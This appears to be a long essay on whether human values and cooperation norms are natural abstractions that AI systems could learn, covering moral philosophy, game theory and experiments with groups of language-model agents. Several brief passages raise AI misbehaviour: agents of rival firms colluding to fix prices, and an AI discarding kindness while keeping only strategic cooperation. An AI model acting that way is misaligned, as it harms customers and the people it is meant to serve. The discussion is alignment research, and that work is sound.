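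People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation alone. Human writing contains many judgements that rest on these assumptions, such as "I ate the cake and regretted it", and an AI system trained on it can learn to make similar ones. But treating such judgements as the standard for what people want is also a normative assumption.

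### Several concepts with one name

In *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* (2022), a series of daily posts, Charlie Steiner worried that too many natural abstractions might fit the name "human values", the opposite of the usual worry. People have several ways of talking about one another, each with its own basic concepts, and more than one of these concepts is called "human values". If one of them is a natural abstraction, Steiner thinks it just as plausible that nearly all are, and they may even blend into one another. A few examples are enough to pick out Byrnes's power outlets because no other likely candidate is close in meaning. When there are more candidates with similar meanings, designers have to choose their examples more carefully and be better at telling good results from bad ones.

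*Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, shows how close the candidates can be. Alexander describes four levels at which people can hold the value behind punishment. At the first, they work out what will deter crime. At the second, they feel angry at someone who wrongs them. At the third, they believe that justice is real and that an unavenged crime puts it out of balance. At the fourth, they insist that wrongdoers suffer whether or not this prevents any crime.

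Calling deterrence the real value and the other three mistakes again requires deciding what is desire and what is error. Alexander points out that the wish to help others may have begun as a way into networks of people who return favours. If only the original function counts, kindness to strangers who can never repay it is also a mistake.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if efficient learners favour it more strongly and their models of the world represent it more simply. AI systems should therefore tend to use the most natural concept in a cluster. For values, the essay guesses, without confidence, that this concept is "the minimal latents of ideal values". The discussion below the essay describes this as a minimal model of what the different models of human values have in common. One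 reply to a commenter says such a model would be useful because it would be safe to have an AI system optimize for it.

The essay defines ideal values as those that fully informed people would be happy for powerful systems to pursue. Someone therefore has to separate them from other human values before looking for the minimum, and that separation is much of what the natural abstraction was supposed to provide.

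Punishment tests whether the minimum could guide action. All four levels favour punishing a guilty person when this will deter others. But suppose a murderer is dying alone on an island and nobody will ever learn what happens there. Deterrence gives no reason to punish him, the third and fourth levels require it, and anger depends on who is there to feel it, so the shared minimum doesn't settle what to do. A system that did nothing in such cases would in effect be following deterrence. The minimum also omits the rule against punishing the innocent, because punishing an innocent person whom everybody believes guilty can deter crime as effectively as punishing the real culprit.

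A small core shared by different versions of human values might still be useful as a limit on a system with a narrow task. A system that repairs bridges doesn't need a theory of punishment, but it does need to avoid killing people, which nearly every version of human values condemns. But a system that optimized for the common core would give no weight to anything outside it. If only some versions included a dislike of repetition, the system would have no reason to stop replaying its one best experience.

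## The case that moral concepts are disputed, vague or without a descriptive pattern

People could agree on every fact about the murderer dying on the island and still disagree about whether to punish him. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie took such disagreement as evidence that there are no objective values. He held that people intend their moral claims to describe such values, and concluded that the claims are all false.

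One of Mackie's arguments starts from how much moral codes vary between societies, periods and classes. Scientists disagree too, but usually because they have too little evidence. Moral disagreement seems to come from differences in how people live. For example, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the other way round. Mackie thought this explained the variation better than the idea that everyone perceives the same values, but most people do so badly.

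The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) collects several replies from moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths. Some disagreements are only apparent. If polygamy suits the conditions of one society but not another, people who judge it differently may share a more basic principle. Other disputes depend on non-moral beliefs, as when two people differ about the death penalty because only one thinks it deters murder. People also resist moral views that condemn what they want to do, which may be why they argue more about ethics than about chemistry. Finally, realism doesn't require an answer to every moral question. Enoch's *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* describes the realist as claiming only that some moral truths are objective.

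It is uncertain how much disagreement these replies explain. *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* (Smyth, 2019) argues that it is harder to explain why whole populations fail to converge than philosophers often assume, and criticizes in particular explanations that appeal to ignorance of non-moral facts. Utilitarians and Kantians know the same facts and each other's arguments, and they still disagree about what makes an act right. But nearly everyone accepts that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children.

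Mackie's explanation of moral disagreement, that people's moral views reflect their ways of life, matters more to the question of natural abstractions than his conclusion that there are no moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the explanation could be true whether or not there are moral facts. If it is right, a society's moral code should leave traces in its marriages, stories and quarrels, and an outsider could infer the code from any large enough sample of them. That would make each code a natural latent for its own society. But there would be many codes, and an observer could know them all without finding a single concept of morality that they share.

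### Vague boundaries

The concept of a tree has vague boundaries too. No exact height separates a tree from a shrub, and two botanists may classify a four-metre hazel differently without either thinking the other is mistaken. A concept can be this vague and still be a natural abstraction, because the tests for a natural latent only have to hold approximately. As long as most woody plants are clearly trees or clearly shrubs, the few in between hardly affect what an observer can learn about trees.

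Some realists say that moral disputes also concern borderline cases, where there is no right answer to find. But the fiercest disputes don't seem to be about borderline cases. If the death penalty were a borderline case of wrongness, as the hazel is a borderline tree, thoughtful people ought to notice this and become less confident. Instead, many on each side are sure that the other is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Disagreement*, the philosopher Crispin Wright thinks moral realism is acceptable only if every moral disagreement that doesn't come from vagueness must involve some cognitive failing.

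The vagueness of "wrong" is no reason to think it less natural than "tree", which is also vague. But vagueness does not explain a dispute in which both sides are confident and neither is mistaken about the facts.

### Concepts whose proper use is in dispute

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) uses an imaginary sport to explain how disputes over a concept can persist. Teams bowl in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays the game best. One team's supporters care most about speed and another's about direction, though every bowler needs some of both. Each group calls its own team the true champions, knows that others judge by different standards, and keeps trying to win them over.

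Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if it credits someone or something with a valued achievement that has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders. The achievement must also be open to change in ways that nobody can predict. Each side in a dispute over the concept must know that others contest its use, and have some appreciation of their standards.

One could object that the supporters are using one word for two concepts, fast bowling and straight bowling, and would stop arguing if they noticed. Gallie answers by adding two further conditions. All sides must accept the authority of the same original example, such as an admired early team whose play they are trying to continue. It must also be plausible that their rivalry helps to preserve or improve what was good in that example. If these conditions aren't met, the concept may just be confused.

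Gallie's examples include art, democracy and social justice. People understand social justice mainly as either giving people what they have earned or making sure that everyone who cooperates gets the necessities of a worthwhile life. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl run a bakery that earns $1,200 a week. Ana's work brings in $600, Ben's $400, and Carl's, because of a bad back, $200. Each needs $300 a week for a decent life. On the first view it is fair to pay Carl $200, and on the second he should get at least $300. Both sides accept the figures, and neither finds the other's idea strange, since parents urge their children both to show what they can do and to pitch in for the family.

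An observer could still learn a lot about how people use "fair" here. A simple model gives each person a weight w for earnings and 1 − w for need, so that

fair pay for Carl = w × $200 + (1 − w) × $300.

Someone with w = 1 answers $200, and someone with w = 0.5 answers $250. The observer could estimate a person's weight from her other opinions about pay and then predict what she will say about Carl. This fits Wentworth's distinction between the inputs to values and values themselves. Everyone involved has the concepts of earnings and need, but they disagree about the weights. The observer can't use the model to find the correct weight. Taking the average wouldn't settle it, because the average is just one more position in the dispute. On Yudkowsky's view, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes it, "goodness" is similar, in that it has a vast number of nearby concepts and none of them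 is privileged.

Gallie suspects that no purely descriptive concept, such as "tree", is essentially contested. One forester may sort a wood by species and another by age, but it would be odd for them to argue about which is the true way to sort it. Scientists argue about rival theories but largely agree on how to test them, whereas people who disagree about fairness have no agreed test. Gallie still thinks they can argue rationally, because an argument that impresses a committed opponent without converting them may give someone who was already wavering a good reason to change sides.

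Gallie's term "essentially contested" is stronger than his argument supports. Discussing what counts as a Christian life, he concedes that his conditions make endless dispute extremely likely but don't guarantee it. Disputes over some contested concepts might therefore end eventually. Until then, an AI system that learned "fairness" accurately would learn a family of views and who holds them. Its designers would still have to choose among the views or find a way to act on several at once.

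### Do cruel acts have anything in common?

Other philosophers doubt that an outsider could learn even one community's use of a moral word. The doubt is clearest for thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "brave", which both describe and evaluate. A person can be cruel by telling the truth, hiding it, teasing a friend or refusing to speak to him. John McDowell argued that someone who didn't understand why a community cares about cruelty might see no similarity among the acts its members call cruel, and so might be unable to predict which other acts they would call cruel.

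P. S.-H. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) describes the shapelessness thesis as the claim that the actions a moral concept correctly applies to have no "natural commonality". Jonathan Dancy combined this thesis with particularism, the view that good moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. In the version of particularism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers strongest, some moral principles may exist, but a morally sensitive person would not need them and might go wrong by relying on them.

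Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that people learn moral words from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If the examples had nothing descriptive in common, learners would have nothing to pick up. Their chapter *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* illustrates how descriptive facts guide moral judgement. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. When we learn that she had to break it to save a life, we decide that she was right. When we then learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first opinion.

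We can put their point in terms of compression. Suppose half of 1,000 acts are cruel, with no pattern to which ones. The shortest record of which are cruel would be a list of about 1,000 bits, and someone who had learned the labels of 100 acts could only guess at the other 900, getting about 450 right. Children who have heard "cruel" used a few dozen times do much better than chance on new cases, so there must be a rule that is shorter than the list and that a child's brain can store.

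But that limit is generous enough to be compatible with McDowell's view. A child already flinches at other people's pain and knows what humiliation feels like. Perhaps the shortest rule for "cruel" is "whatever strikes someone with these reactions as cruel". Such a rule is short for a learner that has the reactions, or a good model of them, and very long for one that has neither. In description-length notation, K(cruel | human reactions) could be small even if K(cruel) is large. Cruelty would then resemble the shape of the human body, which an alien would learn only by dealing with humans. McDowell's outsider is an extreme case, and an AI system trained on human writing has far more information about human reactions.

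Dancy's particularism also rests on the idea that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another. Pleasure usually makes an act better, but a torturer's pleasure makes it worse. That alone doesn't make moral concepts hard to compress. In the example of the broken promise, the rule "keep promises unless breaking them saves lives on balance" gives all three verdicts, although breaking the promise is wrong in some cases and right in others. A particularist would expect further cases to keep requiring new exceptions, each of which makes the rule longer. If new exceptions become rarer as cases accumulate, a learner can get most cases right with a rule of moderate length, but if they keep coming at the same rate, the rule is hardly better than a list of cases. Neither side in this debate measured whether new exceptions become rarer.

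Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argued from supervenience, the principle that two acts can't differ morally without also differing in some descriptive way. It holds because a moral word applies to an act in virtue of what the act is like. Tsu concluded that this argument doesn't refute shapelessness. It doesn't establish compressibility either, since a complete list of every possible act with its moral verdict would satisfy supervenience but be unusable by any learner.

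In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that whatever makes evaluative concepts seem shapeless isn't specific to evaluation. Trees support this, since a description of their molecules wouldn't reveal what they have in common either. A concept can look shapeless in one vocabulary and have a simple pattern in another. "Cruel" might have a simple pattern in a vocabulary of intentions, suffering and indifference. If so, an observer who could already describe people in those terms could recognize cruelty without sharing their dislike of it.

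### Goodness as a cluster

In 1988, the realist Richard Boyd proposed that goodness has a pattern. He describes it as a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, including friendship, health, control over one's own life, and the enjoyment of art and ideas. Boyd calls the cluster homeostatic because its members tend to sustain one another. For example, healthy people find it easier to keep up friendships, and friends help each other recover from illness. Boyd thinks biological species are clusters of the same kind. Most tigers have stripes and four legs, and common descent keeps such traits together, but an albino tiger with three legs is still a tiger.

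Boyd's proposal comes closest in this debate to treating goodness as a natural latent. If how well a person's life is going shows in her health, friendships and work, an observer could estimate it from any two of these, as the redundancy test requires. Mediation is harder to satisfy. If her friends drive her to the hospital, her friendships and health affect each other directly, and a single overall measure of her life won't account for the whole connection between them. Human needs also compete, as when someone neglects her friends to finish a novel. Whether these goods occur together reliably enough is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between people.

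Boyd also explained how the word "good" could refer to this cluster even though people disagree so much about what is good. People used the word "water" for H₂O long before they knew chemistry, because H₂O was what caused them to use the word. Likewise, Boyd thinks "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates how people use it. They must have some tendency to apply the word correctly, but they can make many serious mistakes. If Boyd is right, people could disagree as much as Mackie observed and still be talking about the same thing.

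### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this comparison between "good" and "water". The philosopher Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where people use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical make-up. Most philosophers agree that the Twin Earth word refers to a different substance from ours, so someone from Earth who says "water is H₂O" does not contradict the people there.

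Horgan and Timmons's version is Moral Twin Earth. Its people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to criticize each other. Suppose our use of "right" is regulated by how much happiness an act produces, and theirs by whether it fulfils certain duties. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. Assuming nothing else reduces the total happiness, people on Earth would call this right, and their twins would call it wrong. On Boyd's theory, as Horgan and Timmons read it, both are correct, because "right" refers to a different property on each planet. Yet they seem to disagree, and the twins may try to stop the surgeon. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) conclude that a realist who treats moral words like the names of natural kinds ends up as a relativist.

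Realists have answered in several ways. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (2018) argues that the example never threatened Boyd's theory, which places a condition on what speakers can know about the property they refer to. David Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) contends that Horgan and Timmons describe the planet in too little detail, and that the sense of disagreement fades once someone fills in the rest. Others suggest that the two peoples are really arguing about which property the word "right" *should* refer to. But the same problem arises for "should", which might also refer to different properties on the two planets.

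An observer who studied both planets would find a different pattern in each planet's judgements, but would also notice that people on both use the word "right" to settle what to do. If Horgan and Timmons are correct, the word has this role for everyone who uses it, even when their judgements follow different patterns. The role could itself be a natural abstraction, because any careful observer of either planet would need to know which word has it. But a system that had learned only the role could not determine whether to help the surgeon.

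### Do words attach to natural properties?

Another reply to Moral Twin Earth depends on naturalness. David Lewis observed that the way people use a word never fully settles what it refers to. For example, everything people have called "green" so far is also "green until the year 2100 and blue afterwards". Lewis proposed that a word refers to the property that best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word. On this view, "green" refers to green because green is much more natural than the alternative. Philosophers call this reference magnetism, because natural properties seem to attract words.

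Mark van Roojen applied the idea to ethics in 2006, and Dunaway and McPherson (2016) developed it further in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*. If one moral property is natural enough, "right" could refer to it on both planets despite the difference in use. As an invented example, suppose that producing the most happiness fits 90% of our uses of "right" and 60% of our twins', while fulfilling duties fits 60% of ours and 90% of theirs. On fit alone, "right" refers to producing the most happiness on Earth and to fulfilling duties on Moral Twin Earth. If producing the most happiness gets a 40-point bonus for naturalness, it scores 130 to 60 on Earth and 100 to 90 on Moral Twin Earth, so "right" refers to it on both. The two peoples then disagree about the same property, and our twins are wrong in 40% of cases.

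Dunaway and McPherson want a single theory to explain why moral words keep their reference so firmly and why many descriptive words do not. This avoids a special rule for ethics, but their solution then works only if some moral property is more natural than its competitors.

Lewis's naturalness differs from that of a natural latent. For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and other properties become less natural as their definitions in those terms get longer. The spin of a single electron is therefore highly natural, and being a tree is not. The tests for a natural latent reverse this ranking, because one electron's spin usually has no effect on anything far away, while many parts of a forest provide the same information about trees. Van Roojen's version measures naturalness relative to a discipline, so being a tree is natural for botany, and rightness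 may be natural for ethics. But that wouldn't show that learners in general would adopt the categories of ethics, which is the point in dispute.

A moral property could also have one kind of naturalness without the other. Some realists believe that moral properties have no causal effects. Such a property might be a reference magnet for moral words, but it would not affect any data, so representing it wouldn't help a system predict the world. A realist could instead drop Lewis's standard and say that words refer to natural latents, which would make reference magnetism directly relevant to AI systems. But happiness and the fulfilment of duties might both pass the tests for natural latents, at least approximately, and the tests don't rank the latents that pass. The realist would need another measure to choose between them, such as how strongly efficient learners favour each concept.

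Something other than naturalness could also explain why "wrong" seems to keep its reference. *Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams, 2018) derives this stability from a theory of how to interpret people's thoughts and assumptions about what is in fact right and wrong. If Williams is correct, the apparent disagreement with our twins is no evidence that wrongness is natural in either sense.

Even a complete theory of reference would leave a practical question open. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about what is right, both in our sense and in the twins' sense. She still has to decide which sense to follow when she acts.

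## The case that cooperation norms arise wherever agents must live together

If people from Earth began trading with their twins on Moral Twin Earth, both sides would soon want rules against cheating, whatever each meant by "right". Game theorists can explain this without mentioning human psychology. Agents with different goals face the same few problems when they interact, and only some kinds of rule solve them. If so, norms of cooperation could be natural abstractions even if human values are not. Most civilizations would then develop these norms independently, as they would the concept of a sphere.

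### How a threat can sustain cooperation

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Dana and Eli exchange sealed boxes of food, and each can send either good food (cooperate) or rubbish (defect). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Dana does better by defecting whatever Eli sends, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, and the same is true of Eli. Two self-interested traders who meet only once will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

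Now suppose that after each exchange there is a probability δ of another. Eli cooperates until Dana defects, and after that he never cooperates again. If Dana always cooperates, she can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If she defects, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

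With a 90% chance of another exchange, Dana can expect 30 points from cooperating and 14 from defecting. With a 25% chance, she can expect 4 and about 5.3, so Eli's threat no longer works. This reasoning doesn't require Dana to be human or to like Eli. But Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that the traders must not know which exchange will be the last. If they knew, they would both defect in that exchange, so the threat would have no force in the one before it, and they would defect there too, and so on back to the first.

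Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play this game repeatedly against one another. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. None of the top eight programs was ever the first to defect. Tit for tat won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. It can never outscore the program it is playing against, but it won because it got other programs to cooperate, while aggressive programs lost points when they played each other.

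Tit for tat's threat is milder than Eli's, so it deters defection only if the players expect a longer future. Against it, a player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3. This is no better than steady cooperation if 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ, or δ ≥ 2/3. The best program also depends on the competition. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if someone had entered it. In the second tournament, someone did, and it finished well down the list.

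### Morality as a set of solutions

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry extended this kind of explanation to morality as a whole. In his theory, morality-as-cooperation, moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human social life. Game theorists and biologists distinguish several such problems, from which Curry derives seven domains of morality.

| Recurring problem | Moral rule |
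|---|---|
| Relatives share genes, so helping them spreads one's own | Care for your family |
| People can achieve more if they act together | Be loyal to your group |
| Either side of an exchange can cheat | Return favours |
| Rivals can settle a contest by displaying strength | Be brave |
| The weaker rival can avoid a costly fight by giving way | Respect your superiors |
| Several people want something they could divide | Share it fairly |
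| Several people want something that one of them already has | Respect other people's property |

Curry and others have tested the theory against records from 60 societies and later 256. If the theory is right, an observer who understood the seven problems could work out roughly what the moral rules would be, so a long list of rules has a fairly short description. But some of the problems are more tied to biology than others. The first arises only among creatures that inherit genes, while cheating can arise between any two agents that trade.

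Agents can also solve a cooperation problem in a way that harms others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, warn that AI agents working for rival firms might cooperate to fix prices. The members of a cartel keep their promises to one another and punish cheats, while their customers pay higher prices.

### Boundaries between agents

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, looks for a basis for norms in the boundaries between agents. Critch's examples in *Boundaries*, a series of essays that began in 2022, include cell membranes, a person's skin, fences and national borders. A boundary has a passive part, such as a person's eyes, through which the outside affects the inside, and an active part, such as her hands, through which the inside affects the outside. The boundary is intact to the extent that the two sides influence each other only through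 it.

This is close to the mediation test for a natural latent. If a boundary is intact, an observer who knows the states of the boundary and its inside can predict what the inside will do next without knowing anything more about the outside. Finding boundaries therefore makes cells, people and countries easier to model, which is a good reason to think many kinds of learner would have the concept of a boundary.

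Critch proposes that respect for boundaries could be a norm that very different agents converge on. For example, boundaries could determine what each side keeps if negotiations fail. Two agents that can't agree on how to share a profit might still agree to leave each other alone.

But a system could recognize boundaries without respecting them, as a burglar does when looking for the door. The concept of a boundary also doesn't settle which crossings are wrong. A surgeon cuts through a patient's skin with permission, while smoke from a factory drifts into the lungs of neighbours who never agreed to it. Nor does a norm of respecting boundaries require anyone to help others, for example by feeding a starving stranger.

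### Many possible terms

Eli's threat can sustain more than one arrangement. Suppose Dana defects in every third exchange, and Eli puts up with it as long as she cooperates in the other two. Dana averages (3 + 3 + 5)/3, or about 3.7 points, and Eli averages (3 + 3 + 0)/3, or 2 points, which is still more than the 1 point he would get if he stopped cooperating. If the two are nearly certain to keep trading, this arrangement is as stable as the equal one.

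The folk theorem generalizes the point. When the future matters enough to the players, they can sustain any achievable set of average payoffs that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could hold them to, which is 1 in this game. Each set is supported by an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) identifies such an equilibrium with a norm, since it includes a way to behave, a test for violations and a punishment.

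A simple bargaining game can have many equilibria. Two players divide ten units by each naming a demand. If the demands add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Suppose one player always demands seven. The other can do no better than to demand three, because asking for more yields nothing and asking for less yields less. The same reasoning holds for every other split, including ten and zero. An observer might therefore find that many societies all have a rule for dividing things, but that the division differs from one society to the next. The concept of such a rule could then be a natural abstraction even though no particular division is.

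An equal split stands out when the players are in the same position, but often they aren't. Stastny and colleagues describe a game in which two agents must pick the same option or get nothing. The first option gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. The first has the larger total, while the second is better for whoever gets less. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product, the standard proposed by the mathematician John Nash. All three standards of fairness are reasonable, but each leads to a different choice.

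Stastny and colleagues trained learning agents separately and then paired them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with partners they hadn't trained with, since there was only one obvious way to cooperate. In games like the one above, they often failed because they had learned different terms. Agents that could switch between several standards of fairness did much better, and in the game above they failed to coordinate only when they shared no standard. But a flexible agent that met an inflexible one ended up with the other's terms, so agents can also gain from being inflexible.

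### Whom the threat protects

Eli's threat to stop cooperating works because Dana would lose a lot if he did. If she would then get P points per exchange instead of 1, she has a reason to cooperate only if δ, the chance of another exchange, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − P). That minimum is 0.8 when P is 2.5 and 1 when P is 3. Above 3, no amount of repetition gives her a reason to cooperate. Dana's incentive to treat Eli well therefore disappears as he becomes less useful to her or less able to retaliate. Infants, animals and future generations are already in this weaker position, and people might be too if AI systems no longer needed them.

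Reputation can protect some of those who can't retaliate, because other people may refuse to deal with anyone who mistreats them. Researchers study reputation with the donor game, in which one player can give up an amount c so that another gains an amount b. As Vallinder and Hughes explain, a rule of helping only those who have helped others can withstand people who never help if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing someone's record. If b is twice c, q must be more than half. But people who help everyone, including cheats, do just as well as those who follow the rule, and if they become common, cheats can return.

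Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for rules without this weakness. They examined 4,096 combinations of a way to judge others as good or bad and a way to act on that judgement, and found that only eight keep cooperation stable. All eight include justified punishment, meaning that someone with a good reputation keeps it when they refuse to help a person with a bad one. This suggests more convergence than the folk theorem does, because very different agents might all arrive at justified punishment. But justified punishment would protect Eli only if onlookers thought it bad to mistreat him and Dana needed the onlookers.

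### Whether kindness depended on human evolution

Agents can cooperate without caring about each other, but people usually want AI systems to care about them. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues against the hope that training AI systems among other agents would make them kind. Kind human ancestors had more children, presumably because others trusted them and allied with them. But kindness, in the sense of partly adopting others' goals, is only one way to win trust. An agent could also build a record of honesty, let others inspect its reasoning, or merge with its allies.

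Soares adds that minds that adopt each other's goals could still differ in how far they do so, how patient they are and which kinds of cheating put them on guard. Human empathy may also depend on a quirk of the brain. If people use the same machinery to model themselves and others, imagining someone else's pain can easily hurt. An AI system with separate machinery for the two might not develop empathy from the same training. A system that reflected on its conflicting motives might also discard its kindness and keep only its strategic reasons for cooperating.

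Soares also gives some evidence for the other side. Sociopaths have not taken over the human population, which suggests that people can often detect those who only pretend to care, and that pretenders do worse as a result. But this evidence comes from human societies, so it fits Wentworth's guess that niceness may be a natural abstraction only where most minds are human.

Commenters on *Niceness is unnatural* disputed how much the accidents of evolution matter. One agreed that niceness won't appear by default but thought it might still have a basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which a mind would become nice and stay that way. This commenter argued that evolution's accidents matter only because they shaped the design of the human mind, and that engineers could use that design without repeating the history that produced it. They added that an agent that already valued altruism,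 and approved of valuing it, would try to resolve its inner conflicts without losing its altruism. They conceded that getting a system to that point is probably hard.

Another commenter said that "contingent" would be a better word than "unnatural", because niceness occurs often in nature. The correction is fair, but these animals share much with humans, including genes to pass on and often young to raise. Byrnes thinks understanding the inborn drives behind human social instincts would help designers, but that copying them exactly into an AI system would be a bad plan. Those drives might work only in a creature with a human body that grows up at human speed in a family.

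### Conventions in groups of language models

Researchers can rerun a group of AI agents to see whether the same norms arise again, which they can't do with human history. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, formed groups of 24 copies of a language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five interactions, and nobody told them that they belonged to a group. Groups built from each of the four models tested still settled on a single letter.

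Ashery and colleagues tested whether different groups reached the same convention by reducing the choice to two letters, Q and M, and running 40 groups per model. All 40 groups settled on the same letter with Llama 3 and with Llama 3.1, as did 36 with Llama 2 and 26 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yet agents with no memories had picked the two letters about equally often. In Llama 3.1, the bias came from how agents reacted to failure. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%.

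Agreement between runs is weak evidence that a convention is natural. The two letters work equally well, and the runs agreed because all the agents were copies of one model and shared its quirk. In mixed groups, the outcome depends on which models are in them. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that, in experiments with seven model families, the stronger model's convention became dominant.

The pattern of contact also affects whether a group settles on one convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours and ran the game 432 times on eight networks. By the end, neighbours matched in 85% to nearly 100% of interactions, depending on the type of network and how much the agents remembered. But different parts of the same network often kept different letters, especially where agents were tightly clustered.

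### Cooperation when agents have something to lose

Choosing a letter involves no conflict of interest. When interests conflict, current language models behave much as the theory of the prisoner's dilemma predicts selfish players would. Tewolde and colleagues found that six recent models consistently defected in games played only once. Repeating the games increased cooperation, but much less when an agent's partners varied. Letting the models sign contracts or hand the decision to a mediator increased cooperation the most.

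*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies written by four models, using the same payoffs as Dana and Eli's. Groups began with four agents of each kind, and successful agents gradually replaced the others until one kind remained. Each of the 12 combinations of model and prompt had 500 runs. Cooperative agents won most often in ten combinations, and neutral agents did in the other two. The neutral agents also cooperated readily with anyone but aggressors. Aggressive agents won 2% to 27% of the runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

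Cooperation did much worse when two thirds of the agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by accident. Aggression then took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance. These models also learned from human writing, which includes much about Axelrod's tournaments, so their strategies are not independent evidence of what non-human minds would invent.

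A small initial difference in generosity may decide whether a group becomes more cooperative. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of 12 agents play the donor game for ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and passed its strategies to newcomers as advice. Cooperation grew in three of the five groups that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and failed in the other two. In the first generation, the three groups where it grew had given away 50% to 54% of their resources on average, and the other two had given away 44% and 47%. All five GPT-4o groups became less generous over time.

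Large groups make it harder to punish any one member. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copied the AI agents of users who earned more. In one of the games, each agent could keep a point or put it into a pot that doubled in value and was shared equally. Contributors got back half of their own point in a group of four but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. Agents could see how many others had contributed but not who, so they couldn't single out a free rider. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up poorer.

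Language models also don't always fall back on an equal split. In negotiations described in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents asked for equal amounts of a shared resource in only 12.5% of rounds. In nearly half of those rounds, the result was worse than it could have been because the agents needed different amounts and hadn't found that out.

All of these experiments measure what agents do, but a norm also includes beliefs about what they ought to do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) asked agents about both. Agents in groups of four received ten points per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Afterwards, each agent privately reported what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. Asking these questions raised contributions in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. In randomly formed groups that could talk before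 contributing, the standard deviation of the agents' answers was eventually about 0.1 points for the typical contribution and 0.3 for the acceptable one. An observer could therefore ask almost any member what the group typically did, but would learn less reliably from one member what the group considered acceptable.

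## Whether a person's values stay the same from one situation to the next

If human values are a stable variable, watching a person in one setting should help predict how she acts in another. Such predictions will often fail if shard theory or another context-bound account is right. Psychologists have argued about a similar question for most of a century, starting with whether honest children are honest in every situation.

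### Honesty in schoolchildren

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in situations where it seemed no one would find out. In one kind of test, the researchers secretly recorded pupils' answers before the pupils marked their own papers with an answer key. In others, children reported their own results in athletic contests or handled coins they could have pocketed.

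The correlation between cheating on one test and cheating on another averaged only about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If a single trait governed all this conduct, mostly the same children should have cheated on each test. The correlation was higher between tests that were more alike. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is largely a set of habits, each specific to a kind of situation.

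Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* extended the argument to personality in general. Scores on personality questionnaires typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.3 with what people did, so they accounted for only 4% to 9% of the variation in behavior (the square of the correlation).

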